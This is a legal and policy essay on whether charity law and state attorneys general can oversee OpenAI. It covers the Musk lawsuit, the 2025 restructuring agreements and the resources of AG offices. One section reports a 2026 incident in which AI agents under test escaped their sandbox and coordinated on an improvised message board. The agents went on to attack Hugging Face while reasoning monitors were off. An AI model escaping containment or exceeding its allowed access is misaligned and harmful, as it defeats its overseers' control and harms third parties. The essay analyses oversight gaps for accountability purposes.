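# Can charity law govern frontier AI developers?

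## How charity law came to apply to OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated purpose (the Mission) is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A for-profit company now runs the business, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Because of that control, charity law applies and involves the attorneys general (AGs) of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where its founders incorporated it. An AG is a US state's chief legal officer, and one of the office's oldest jobs is to protect charitable assets for the public.

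No charity controls OpenAI's main rivals among the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), so no attorney general has this kind of say over them. Charity law developed around hospitals, schools, churches and foundations. Whether it can adequately govern a company that builds AGI depends on what it requires, of whom, and who can enforce it.

### What makes a charity

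A nonprofit corporation can earn revenue and pay its executives reasonable salaries, but it cannot issue stock, pay dividends or hand profits to the people who control it. Carlson and Calder, two assistant attorneys general, call this the nondistribution constraint in their handbook chapter *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (2018). The law requires the corporation to use all its assets for its charitable purpose, which must benefit the public. The corporation has to apply to the federal tax authority for tax exemption, but its status as a charity under state law does not necessarily depend on the outcome.

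The charitable trust is an older legal device that attaches to particular property, whereas a corporation is an organisation with a board and a charter. In a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a giver (the settlor) who shows an intention to create the trust. A gift to a nonprofit corporation can create one. For example, money given to a university "to support medical research" creates a trust, but money given for the university's general purposes does not. OpenAI's lawyers later relied on that distinction.

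Directors of a charitable corporation owe it fiduciary duties. Carlson and Calder list three: care (making informed decisions), loyalty (putting the charity's interests above their own), and obedience (following the law and keeping to the organisation's mission). Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, but a charity has none, so its directors owe these duties to the organisation and its purpose, and through them to the public. The business judgment rule allows directors to be wrong, provided they acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed they were serving the corporation.

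A charitable purpose can fail, for example when the programme a fund supports shuts down. A court can then apply the doctrine of cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", and redirect the assets to a similar purpose. It may do so if the original purpose has become unlawful, contrary to public policy, impossible to achieve or wasteful. Difficulty raising capital is not one of these grounds. The assets stay charitable whether or not the court redirects them. The same principle applies when a nonprofit hospital is sold to a for-profit chain, and the attorney general must ensure that the proceeds continue to serve the community.

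### From nonprofit to subsidiary

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. By 2017 they thought building AGI would take more money than donors would give. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from [Musk]" and convert it without him. Musk left the board in February 2018.

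In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, though the cap was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI moved all its employees into the subsidiary, along with substantially all the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

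The nonprofit's board kept formal control throughout, and in 2023 it used that control to briefly remove Altman as chief executive. Altman had already shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, according to the court record on FindLaw. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Charity law forbids private benefit, which is the use of charitable assets to enrich insiders or investors.

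### Who may go to court

If any of this broke the charity's obligations, very few people had standing, which is the right to bring a particular legal claim. Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, explained in a comment on an earlier lawsuit by Musk that usually only a charity's other fiduciaries and the state attorney general can challenge its directors. Donors cannot, because a gift stops being their property once the charity has it. Members of the public cannot either, although the charity exists to benefit them.

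Limiting who can sue protects charities. Many pursue causes that other people detest, and if anyone could sue, opponents could wear them down with nuisance suits, competitors could use litigation to extract value from them, and good directors would be harder to recruit. But when the attorney general does nothing, usually nobody else can act. Brakman Reiser thought Musk was "surely the wrong person" to sue OpenAI and was unsure whether anyone else would.

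California courts have loosened the rule somewhat. In 1964 the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees. The Restatement, the standard summary of American trust law, still excluded settlors then, but its 2012 edition expressly lets them sue. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer edition and let Musk proceed.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, much of it through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a sponsoring organisation owns the money and the donor only recommends where it goes. He sued in federal court in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, among other claims, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI replied that he had given up his rights when he gave the money, and that his gifts were for general purposes and so created no trust. Musk said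 he had given the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026), leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The nine jurors were advisory, and the judge had the final decision. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, they found that Musk had sued too late under a three-year time limit. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI pointed to its 2019 for-profit subsidiary, whose terms Altman had sent him in advance. Because the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form, it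 never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk had wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It set no such precedent, since the court never decided whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. An appeal would probably fail, because the judge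 called the timing a factual question and said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh thought successful grounds for appeal on such a point were very rare. No appellate ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

A donor with enormous wealth got past the standing rule and obtained his opponents' private notes, but still got no answer on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Even his win on standing rests on one trial judge's reading of California law, which other courts need not follow. In practice, enforcement stayed with the attorneys general.

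### The restructuring agreements

In the autumn of 2024, news emerged that OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Delaware's attorney general (AG), Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. OpenAI published its plan that December. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with a minority stake in an AI company, and state AGs would have lost nearly all their oversight of the company itself.

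OpenAI abandoned that plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Jennings has an interest in claiming that credit, and Musk's suit and a public campaign were also pressing OpenAI at the time. But the federal court had refused to block the conversion that March, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. The campaigners' own statement, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal and attributed most of the improvements to the AGs' demands, though it still judged the outcome contrary to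 the charitable mission.

Two documents from October 2025 set out the demands: Delaware's Statement of No Objection and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI made a series of commitments, and in return the attorneys general did not object to the restructuring, which gave the Foundation about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Such agreements are a familiar tool, and the National Association of Attorneys General describes settlements in which a charity agrees to change its practices, report periodically or accept monitoring. Either side can take a dispute over California's agreement to the state court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

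The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of share, Class N. While it holds these shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Class N right does not depend on the Foundation's ordinary shares, the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warned prospective investors of this before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely appointing and supervising themselves. The agreements required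 a second Foundation-only director within a year.

The PBC's directors may weigh profit against the Mission in most business decisions. On safety and security, they may consider only the Mission, and the agreement expressly rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Under the structure in place from 2019 to 2025, the Mission took priority over profit in all decisions, so the rule preserves part of that broader duty. How much it preserves depends on what counts as safety and security, and Aguilar and Bracy note that the PBC's articles of incorporation do not define this.

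The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is meant to apply the rule day to day. It oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, and a contract with the PBC gives it an effective right of approval. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director but may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A board resolution of September 2024 describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment.

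The AGs' own access to the company is narrower. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. This gives the AG time to examine a deal and, if necessary, go to court, but the clause contains no express veto. It does not require notice of a new model's release. OpenAI must also warn the AG of material changes to the committee's authority, and senior PBC staff must be available to meet the AG's office every quarter. The public gets a report at least once a year on the PBC's progress towards the Mission, which Delaware law does not otherwise require of such companies.

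### The case for charity law

A defender of charity law can argue fairly directly from these terms. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Mission, and they choose the PBC's board and can stop a release through the committee. If they appoint people who undermine the Mission, or allow a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, an AG can take them to court without a new statute. Not For Private Gain reads the agreements the same way, at least in principle.

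The argument depends on three premises. The first is that the purpose is enforceable, meaning a judge could tell whether a particular decision fulfills or breaches a duty to benefit all of humanity. Musk v. Altman did not test this. The second is that the enforcer is able and independent. An attorney general would need the expertise to follow a frontier developer's work and the will to confront the developer, because the standing rule lets almost nobody else sue. The third is that the law covers the decisions on which safety depends and the developers that make them. The agreements bind only one company, and they put the Mission strictly ahead of profit only on safety and security issues.

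## Can a duty to benefit all of humanity be enforced?

The main objection to relying on charity law starts from the vagueness of the Mission. A judge enforcing a hospital's purpose can check whether the hospital still treats patients, but the Mission's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and there is no result to inspect until someone builds AGI.

### Why few decisions would count as a breach

The Mission is compatible with policies that contradict each other. OpenAI could publish its models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) so that everyone can use them, or keep them secret to stop terrorists from using them. It could race to build AGI before a less careful company does, or slow down and urge others to do the same. It could sell to the military to help protect democracies, or refuse for fear of speeding up an arms race. Sensible people support each of these policies, and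 a director could vote for any of them while sincerely trying to benefit humanity.

Under the business judgment rule, courts would defer to directors who chose any of these policies carefully and in good faith. Courts can still enforce a narrow charitable purpose under this rule, because directors of a cancer charity, for example, could not plausibly claim that spending its money on an opera house fights cancer. But almost any decision an AI company makes has some plausible connection to benefiting humanity, so an attorney general would usually have to show that the directors enriched themselves, never looked into the matter or did not believe their own explanation.

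None of this makes the Mission void. Plenty of charities have purposes as broad as "advancing education", and attorneys general can still act against their directors for self-dealing or missing money. The worry is that charity law would hold an OpenAI director accountable for stealing from the Foundation but not for carelessly approving a dangerous model.

### Narrower duties inside the broad one

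Delaware's supreme court gave enforcers some help in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. The court repeated that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions. But it added that the people who run a corporation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the assets, and that the corporation has no power to take actions that plainly threaten the purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the ruling applies to its directors. For example, promising one investor exclusive use of AGI would breach the Mission on any reading. The ruling is less useful where reasonable people disagree, as they often do about whether to test a model for another month.

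A court can look at other evidence of what a charity's founders meant when its founding words are unclear. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, provides some. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September assessment of OpenAI's compliance that the restructuring agreements require the PBC to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the Mission.

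An AG could therefore invoke the promise if OpenAI kept competing with such a project. Someone would still have to decide whether the rival's values were compatible and whether it was close enough to building AGI, and OpenAI's board would presumably claim the right to decide. Other evidence of the founders' intentions is less helpful to an enforcer. Their discussions of a for-profit structure in 2017 suggest that they did not think the Mission ruled one out.

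The rule in the restructuring agreements that only the Mission counts in safety and security decisions is a better answer to the objection. A judge applying it would have to determine only what the directors took into account, not what benefits humanity. Ordinary evidence such as minutes and emails might show, for example, that a board approved a risky test because a rival was about to launch a product. But companies rarely leave such clear records, and directors can easily restate commercial reasons in terms of the Mission. They can say that revenue pays for safety research, or that being first keeps AGI out of worse hands. A director who sincerely believed this could argue that only the Mission had counted.

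The public does not know which decisions the directors treat as safety decisions under the rule. Refusing to release a model that could help design a pathogen is plainly a safety decision. It is less clear whether the rule covers the monitoring team's budget, or the choice of a design that costs less to run but makes the model harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security", either for this rule or for the Safety and Security Committee's right of approval. Since that right rests on a contract, OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the contract's wording.

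The clearest terms are the easiest to enforce. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and ten months after the restructuring it had not done so. It had appointed two new directors, but both sit on the Foundation and PBC boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A court could quickly establish whether OpenAI has met such a deadline. Enforcing the deadline is a modest goal compared with enforcing the Mission, but a director with no seat on the PBC's board is better placed to challenge the PBC.

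### Why a fair price may not be enough

Attorneys general have experience with charities that become businesses, much of it from hospital sales. If the price is fair, the proceeds can endow a new foundation with a similar purpose, such as paying for clinics in the same town. The hospital may well keep treating patients under its new owner. The charity's purpose can survive the sale because the money can buy more of the care the hospital provided.

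If OpenAI were a hospital, the AG's main job would have been to value the nonprofit's interest and make sure it received that much. The Foundation looks rich by that standard, with a stake that Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September. But when the campaigners opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan, they argued that no amount of money could replace control of AGI. The charity existed to influence how AGI is built and who benefits, and a foundation with a fortune but no control could not regain that influence with money. It could fund medical research or AI safety studies, but it could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

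OpenAI (2025) presented its history differently in a letter to Bonta that May. It wrote that the founders had chosen a public charity because they believed it would be "the most effective vehicle" for the Mission, and that OpenAI had since "evolved its structure" to pursue the Mission against intense competition from for-profit companies. On this view, the nonprofit form was always a means of pursuing the Mission, and directors may change it when circumstances change.

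This argument has some merit. A charity in full control of a laboratory that had run out of money would have little influence over AGI, so an attorney general who insisted on the original structure might have preserved control of something unimportant. But the argument has no obvious limit, because competition could justify giving up a little control each time the company needs capital, until none is left. OpenAI's first plan would have given up most of it at once. If the company is right about how much AGI will matter, the power to overrule the company is much more central to the charity's purpose than owning a building is to a hospital's. The campaigners therefore have the stronger case, and the attorneys general's agreements partly reflect it, since they preserved some control as well as a financial stake.

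### What an attorney general would have to prove

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to build a legal case on these duties. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models by running them as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other, but they escaped those limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

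Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence of events from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not understand the significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. About 700 agents later took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed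 five customer datasets.

Employees made the decisions in this account, and an employee's mistake, even a bad one, is not automatically a director's breach. Delaware courts hold directors responsible for poor oversight if they made no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks or consciously ignored warning signs. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The company was for-profit, but a court would be unlikely to expect less of a charity's directors.

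OpenAI has a safety committee, so an AG would struggle to show that the directors had set up no oversight at all. A claim that they ignored warning signs is more promising, since there were several between May and July, but it would depend on whether anyone told the directors about them. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part in these events, or had heard about the earlier failures to contain the models. If the committee knew on 5 July that agents had crashed a server, and let testing resume without asking questions, an AG would have the beginnings of a case. If nobody told the committee, the better claim might be that the reporting system existed only on paper.

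To bring a claim under the restructuring agreements, the AG would not have to prove bad faith, but would need evidence that the PBC's directors had weighed something other than the Mission. The best place to look for that evidence is the decision to resume on 7 July. If a director approved it to protect a launch date, that would breach the rule. If engineers thought the patch had solved the problem, the decision was an error of judgement, and the directors may never have considered it. Not For Private Gain argued that the disclosures "strongly suggest" the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. This is a persuasive argument that the company was careless, but it does not establish the company's motive.

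OpenAI's own safety policies could supply a firmer standard, because a judge can compare conduct with a written policy far more easily than with the good of humanity. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release, covers models in internal use and provides for stopping development at a "critical" level of capability. OpenAI paused some training and testing when a model called Astra approached that level in hacking. It then designated Astra critical before it had written the safeguards for critical models into the framework. On 28 August, having promised to update the framework and adopt new safeguards, it restarted its largest training run. However, breaking an internal policy does not by itself breach a fiduciary duty.

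### The committee's record

There is some evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that the committee's requests for information or data had also delayed a model on many other occasions. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

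This supports the defenders of charity law, because a committee that answers only to the Mission made a commercial company delay releases. But Kolter did not say enough to show which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what danger, and a lack of resistance could mean either that OpenAI respects the committee or that the delays did it little harm. The trial also ended two months before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, which delaying a release would not have prevented because it happened during testing. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to follow the company's experiments closely, but its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money.

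### California's suit and Delaware's subpoena

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither specific to charities. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as safety. California's newer AI safety law had not even required OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

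Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing; it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. He wants the court to end the practices, order the surrender of any resulting profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

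With these claims, Bonta does not have to prove the hardest parts of a charity case, which are what each director knew and whether the directors had the Mission in mind. He can concentrate on what the company did and what it told the public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he compared AI to cars and toys at a press conference, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That principle would apply equally to a company that had never been a charity. The same month, four advocacy groups invoked the same statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026).

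Bonta named the Foundation, but this may mean little, because lawyers commonly name a parent organisation along with the company it controls. The advocacy groups also named the Foundation, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) included it in a subpoena about the intrusion, issued under that state's deceptive trade practices law.

The caption of Bonta's complaint shows that, after a serious safety failure at OpenAI, he put general business law first, despite his special powers over the company. While the restructuring was still only a proposal, the *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* had urged him to investigate the abuse of nonprofit assets and bring a charity case. The caption doesn't prove that he has given up on charity law. The complaint's introduction mentions neither charitable duties nor the 2025 agreement, but the Unfair Competition Law's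 ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, potentially including charity law. He could also bring a separate claim later.

The facts Bonta alleges would still matter in a charity case. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He now blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he can prove that and trace it to decisions by the PBC's directors, he will have much of the evidence for a breach of the agreement. So far he has had trouble getting documents, and he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

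*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has served its own investigative subpoena. The subpoena may or may not be an attempt to enforce the Mission, because Jennings's office can investigate consumer fraud as well as the conduct of charities. Under either law, her investigators could ask for the Safety and Security Committee's minutes from May to July, which should show what the committee knew before the attack.

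## Do state attorneys general have the means and the independence?

If Delaware's investigators obtain the safety committee's minutes, someone will have to judge whether the directors asked sensible questions about containing AI agents. State charity offices did not hire people for that kind of work, and most have few staff.

### Small offices, growing workload

The Urban Institute and Columbia Law School carried out the first systematic study of these offices, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016). They analysed the law in 56 states and territories, surveyed 61 offices in 2013 and 2014 (92 per cent replied), and interviewed officials at 39 of them. They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff overseeing charities across 48 jurisdictions. Charity work took up less than one full-time job in 31 per cent of those jurisdictions, and only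 19 per cent had the equivalent of ten or more full-time staff.

The offices most often pursued fundraising abuses, which 62 per cent listed as a common area of enforcement, compared with 36 per cent for governance. Nearly all enforced the law by writing letters to charities, and most also used settlements. This approach is sensible for a local charity that misleads its donors, but poor preparation for supervising a frontier developer.

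The survey kept each state's answers anonymous, so it does not show how many people California or Delaware employed, and its data are more than a decade old. Newer evidence is less precise but consistent with it. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reported that states' resources for this work had stayed largely the same while the number of charities grew. More than 300,000 new charities gained tax exemption between 2020 and 2023. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues are regulators and have an interest in bigger budgets, but the 2016 study also found little growth, with 53 per cent of offices reporting the same number of staff as in 2008.

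In March 2024 Brakman Reiser wrote that attorneys general were "notoriously underresourced" and that a suit against OpenAI's leaders could infuriate several technology billionaires. She wondered whether even an attorney general with grave concerns would accept the legal costs and the political fallout.

### What the two offices achieved

The two offices did more than that prediction suggested. Delaware's Department of Justice reviewed the deal for over a year, worked with California's office, and hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. During the review OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. Brakman Reiser was right, for the time being, that neither attorney general would sue, but they showed that a small office can hire the help it needs for one very large transaction.

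Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator whose advocacy group had opposed OpenAI's first plan, assessed the agreements a week later. He thought the result was much better than formalising how OpenAI already behaved in 2024, when it acted like a for-profit company with a nonprofit attached, but close to a catastrophe compared with what the founders had promised in 2015.

Whitmer was most troubled by the loss of nonprofit control over AGI. Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not have covered AGI, which the nonprofit would have governed for the public. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032, even if OpenAI builds AGI before then, and the PBC can sell AGI like any other product. Whitmer did not think the attorneys general had protected the public's claim.

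This may partly reflect who advised the attorneys general. A bank can estimate what 26 per cent of a company is worth, but there is no market price for exclusive control of AGI. Delaware's announcement mentions lawyers and financial advisers but no specialists in AI safety. That was reasonable for a deal about shares and voting rights, but it would be a poor choice for supervising the company afterwards, when the attorneys general need to know whether a test environment is secure or whether a safety team has enough computing power to do its job.

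### Who pays for routine monitoring

The agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI lets the attorney general hire experts to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, and it requires the Foundation to reimburse the reasonable direct costs. The Foundation can easily afford this, and because the attorney general picks the experts, OpenAI's money should not compromise their advice.

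But the clause covers only those rare transactions, such as a change of control or a move out of the state. If Bonta wanted an engineer to prepare questions for the quarterly meeting with senior PBC staff, or to check OpenAI's explanation of how its agents escaped, the clause wouldn't oblige the Foundation to pay. The money would presumably come from his own budget, which also has to cover everything else his office does. The agreement therefore doesn't fund expert scrutiny of the daily work that determines whether OpenAI's models are safe.

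California and OpenAI could fix this fairly cheaply by extending the clause to routine monitoring. But experts would still need documents, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI has obstructed his inquiry into the summer's hacks (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

States can also pool their staff. Atkins and colleagues recommend this so that small offices can take on cases they could not manage alone. For example, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI in June 2026. New York's subpoena demanded records on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models, and internal policies.

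Most of these subjects are consumer protection matters, and none directly concerns the Mission or the Foundation's control of the PBC. At most two of the 42 offices had negotiated the restructuring agreements. The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI and Altman, filed that same month, also relies on general law, namely the state's deceptive practices act and public nuisance.

Pooling therefore gives the states more lawyers to investigate how ChatGPT treats its users, but it does little to reduce the work of the two offices that oversee the charity. It might help those offices indirectly if the coalition obtains internal policies or model records that are also relevant to safety.

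### Local politics and the Hershey sale

Even a well-staffed office may not be independent. Voters in a single state elect each of these attorneys general, but the Mission's beneficiaries live everywhere. Delaware's announcement says that its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, meaning "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, but hardly any of them can vote in Delaware.

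A dispute over the Hershey Company shows what can happen when a charity's purpose conflicts with local interests. The Milton Hershey School Trust, a charitable trust in Pennsylvania, funds a boarding school for poor children and controls the chocolate company, with roughly 30 per cent of the shares and more than 75 per cent of the votes. Keeping so much of a charity's money in one company is risky, and the trustees believed that the state attorney general's office had been pressing them to diversify. In July 2002 the Wall Street Journal revealed that they planned to sell control of the company.

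The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor at the time. Residents feared for their jobs, and Fisher went to court to stop the sale. His office conceded that diversifying would be desirable for the Trust, but argued that a sale would hurt the company's workers and that the public at large was the true beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefits from a charitable trust through its specific purpose, which here was the school.

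A judge granted a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Two weeks later the trustees voted ten to seven to reject all the bids, including one of $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, which had promised to keep the local factories open.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost with an event study, which separates the effect of news on a share price from the market's ordinary movements. They first used 100 trading days before the announcement to estimate how Hershey's shares normally moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In their model, the expected return on a given day is λ + φM, where M is the index's return that day, φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares follow the index, and λ is a constant specific to Hershey. They subtracted the expected return from the actual return and attributed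 the difference, called the abnormal return, to the news.

Hershey's abnormal return was 25.5 per cent on the day the plan to sell the company became public, and nearly minus 12 per cent on the first trading day after the trustees abandoned the plan. Klick and Sitkoff applied the first figure to Hershey's market value of $10.7 billion and concluded that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $2.4 billion to $3 billion. The Trust's share of the loss was about $850 million, or 15 per cent of its value that year.

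A single company's shares can jump for unrelated reasons, so Klick and Sitkoff also calculated abnormal returns for 600 randomly chosen days. The announcement and the cancellation still stood out clearly, but the injunction's effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual test. Some competitors' shares had also risen on the day of the announcement, and allowing for that reduced the abnormal return to 22.6 per cent, which is still very large.

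These figures measure what investors thought a sale would be worth. They leave out any harm to workers and the town, and they cannot show why Fisher acted. He was running for office, which gave him an incentive to oppose the sale, and he later ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs, though he lost the election. But his Democratic opponent also opposed the sale, so a less ambitious attorney general might have done the same thing. Fisher's legal argument is better evidence that local interests shaped the decision. He asked a court to restrict a children's charity largely because of how a sale would affect other people in the area.

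The law professor Evelyn Brody, in *Whose Public?* (2004), calls this kind of enforcement parochial and gives other examples. When Banner Health, an Arizona hospital system, sold nursing homes in North Dakota, North Dakota's attorney general fought to keep the proceeds in the state, and Banner eventually paid $1 million to settle. Missouri and Kansas both claimed the money from the sale of a hospital system that straddled their border, and each ended up with its own foundation. Brody admits that a few well-publicised disputes may not be typical. Most relevant to OpenAI, she points out that when an attorney general favours the home state, no other state regulator is responsible for protecting the beneficiaries of a national or international charity.

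### Did politics shape the OpenAI agreements?

California's agreement with OpenAI also serves the state's economic interests. The recitals say that the company generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit for California, and that the PBC will keep hiring in the state and produce "material local and state tax revenue". In the first numbered term, OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of the Foundation and the PBC in California, subject to the directors' duties and the Foundation board's ability to advance the Mission. The California Attorney General's Office announced this commitment alongside the ones on safety and charitable assets.

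A charity regulator can have a good reason to want a headquarters nearby, because a company that moves away may become harder to supervise. However, California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, so a move would not necessarily end Bonta's authority. Supervision also does not explain why the agreement mentions tax revenue. Still, recitals like these create no duties, and OpenAI may have just wanted to advertise its value to the state. They show that California had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI happy, but not that Bonta gave up a safety term to protect that interest.

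Delaware's interest is different, because it collects substantial taxes and fees from the many companies that incorporate there. Losing one company's fees would hardly matter, but others might leave too if state officials gained a reputation for being hostile or blocking big deals. In her announcement, Jennings sounded friendly to business, calling OpenAI "the world leader in the artificial intelligence industry". But she had the same incentive in 2024, when she opened a review that helped to defeat OpenAI's first plan.

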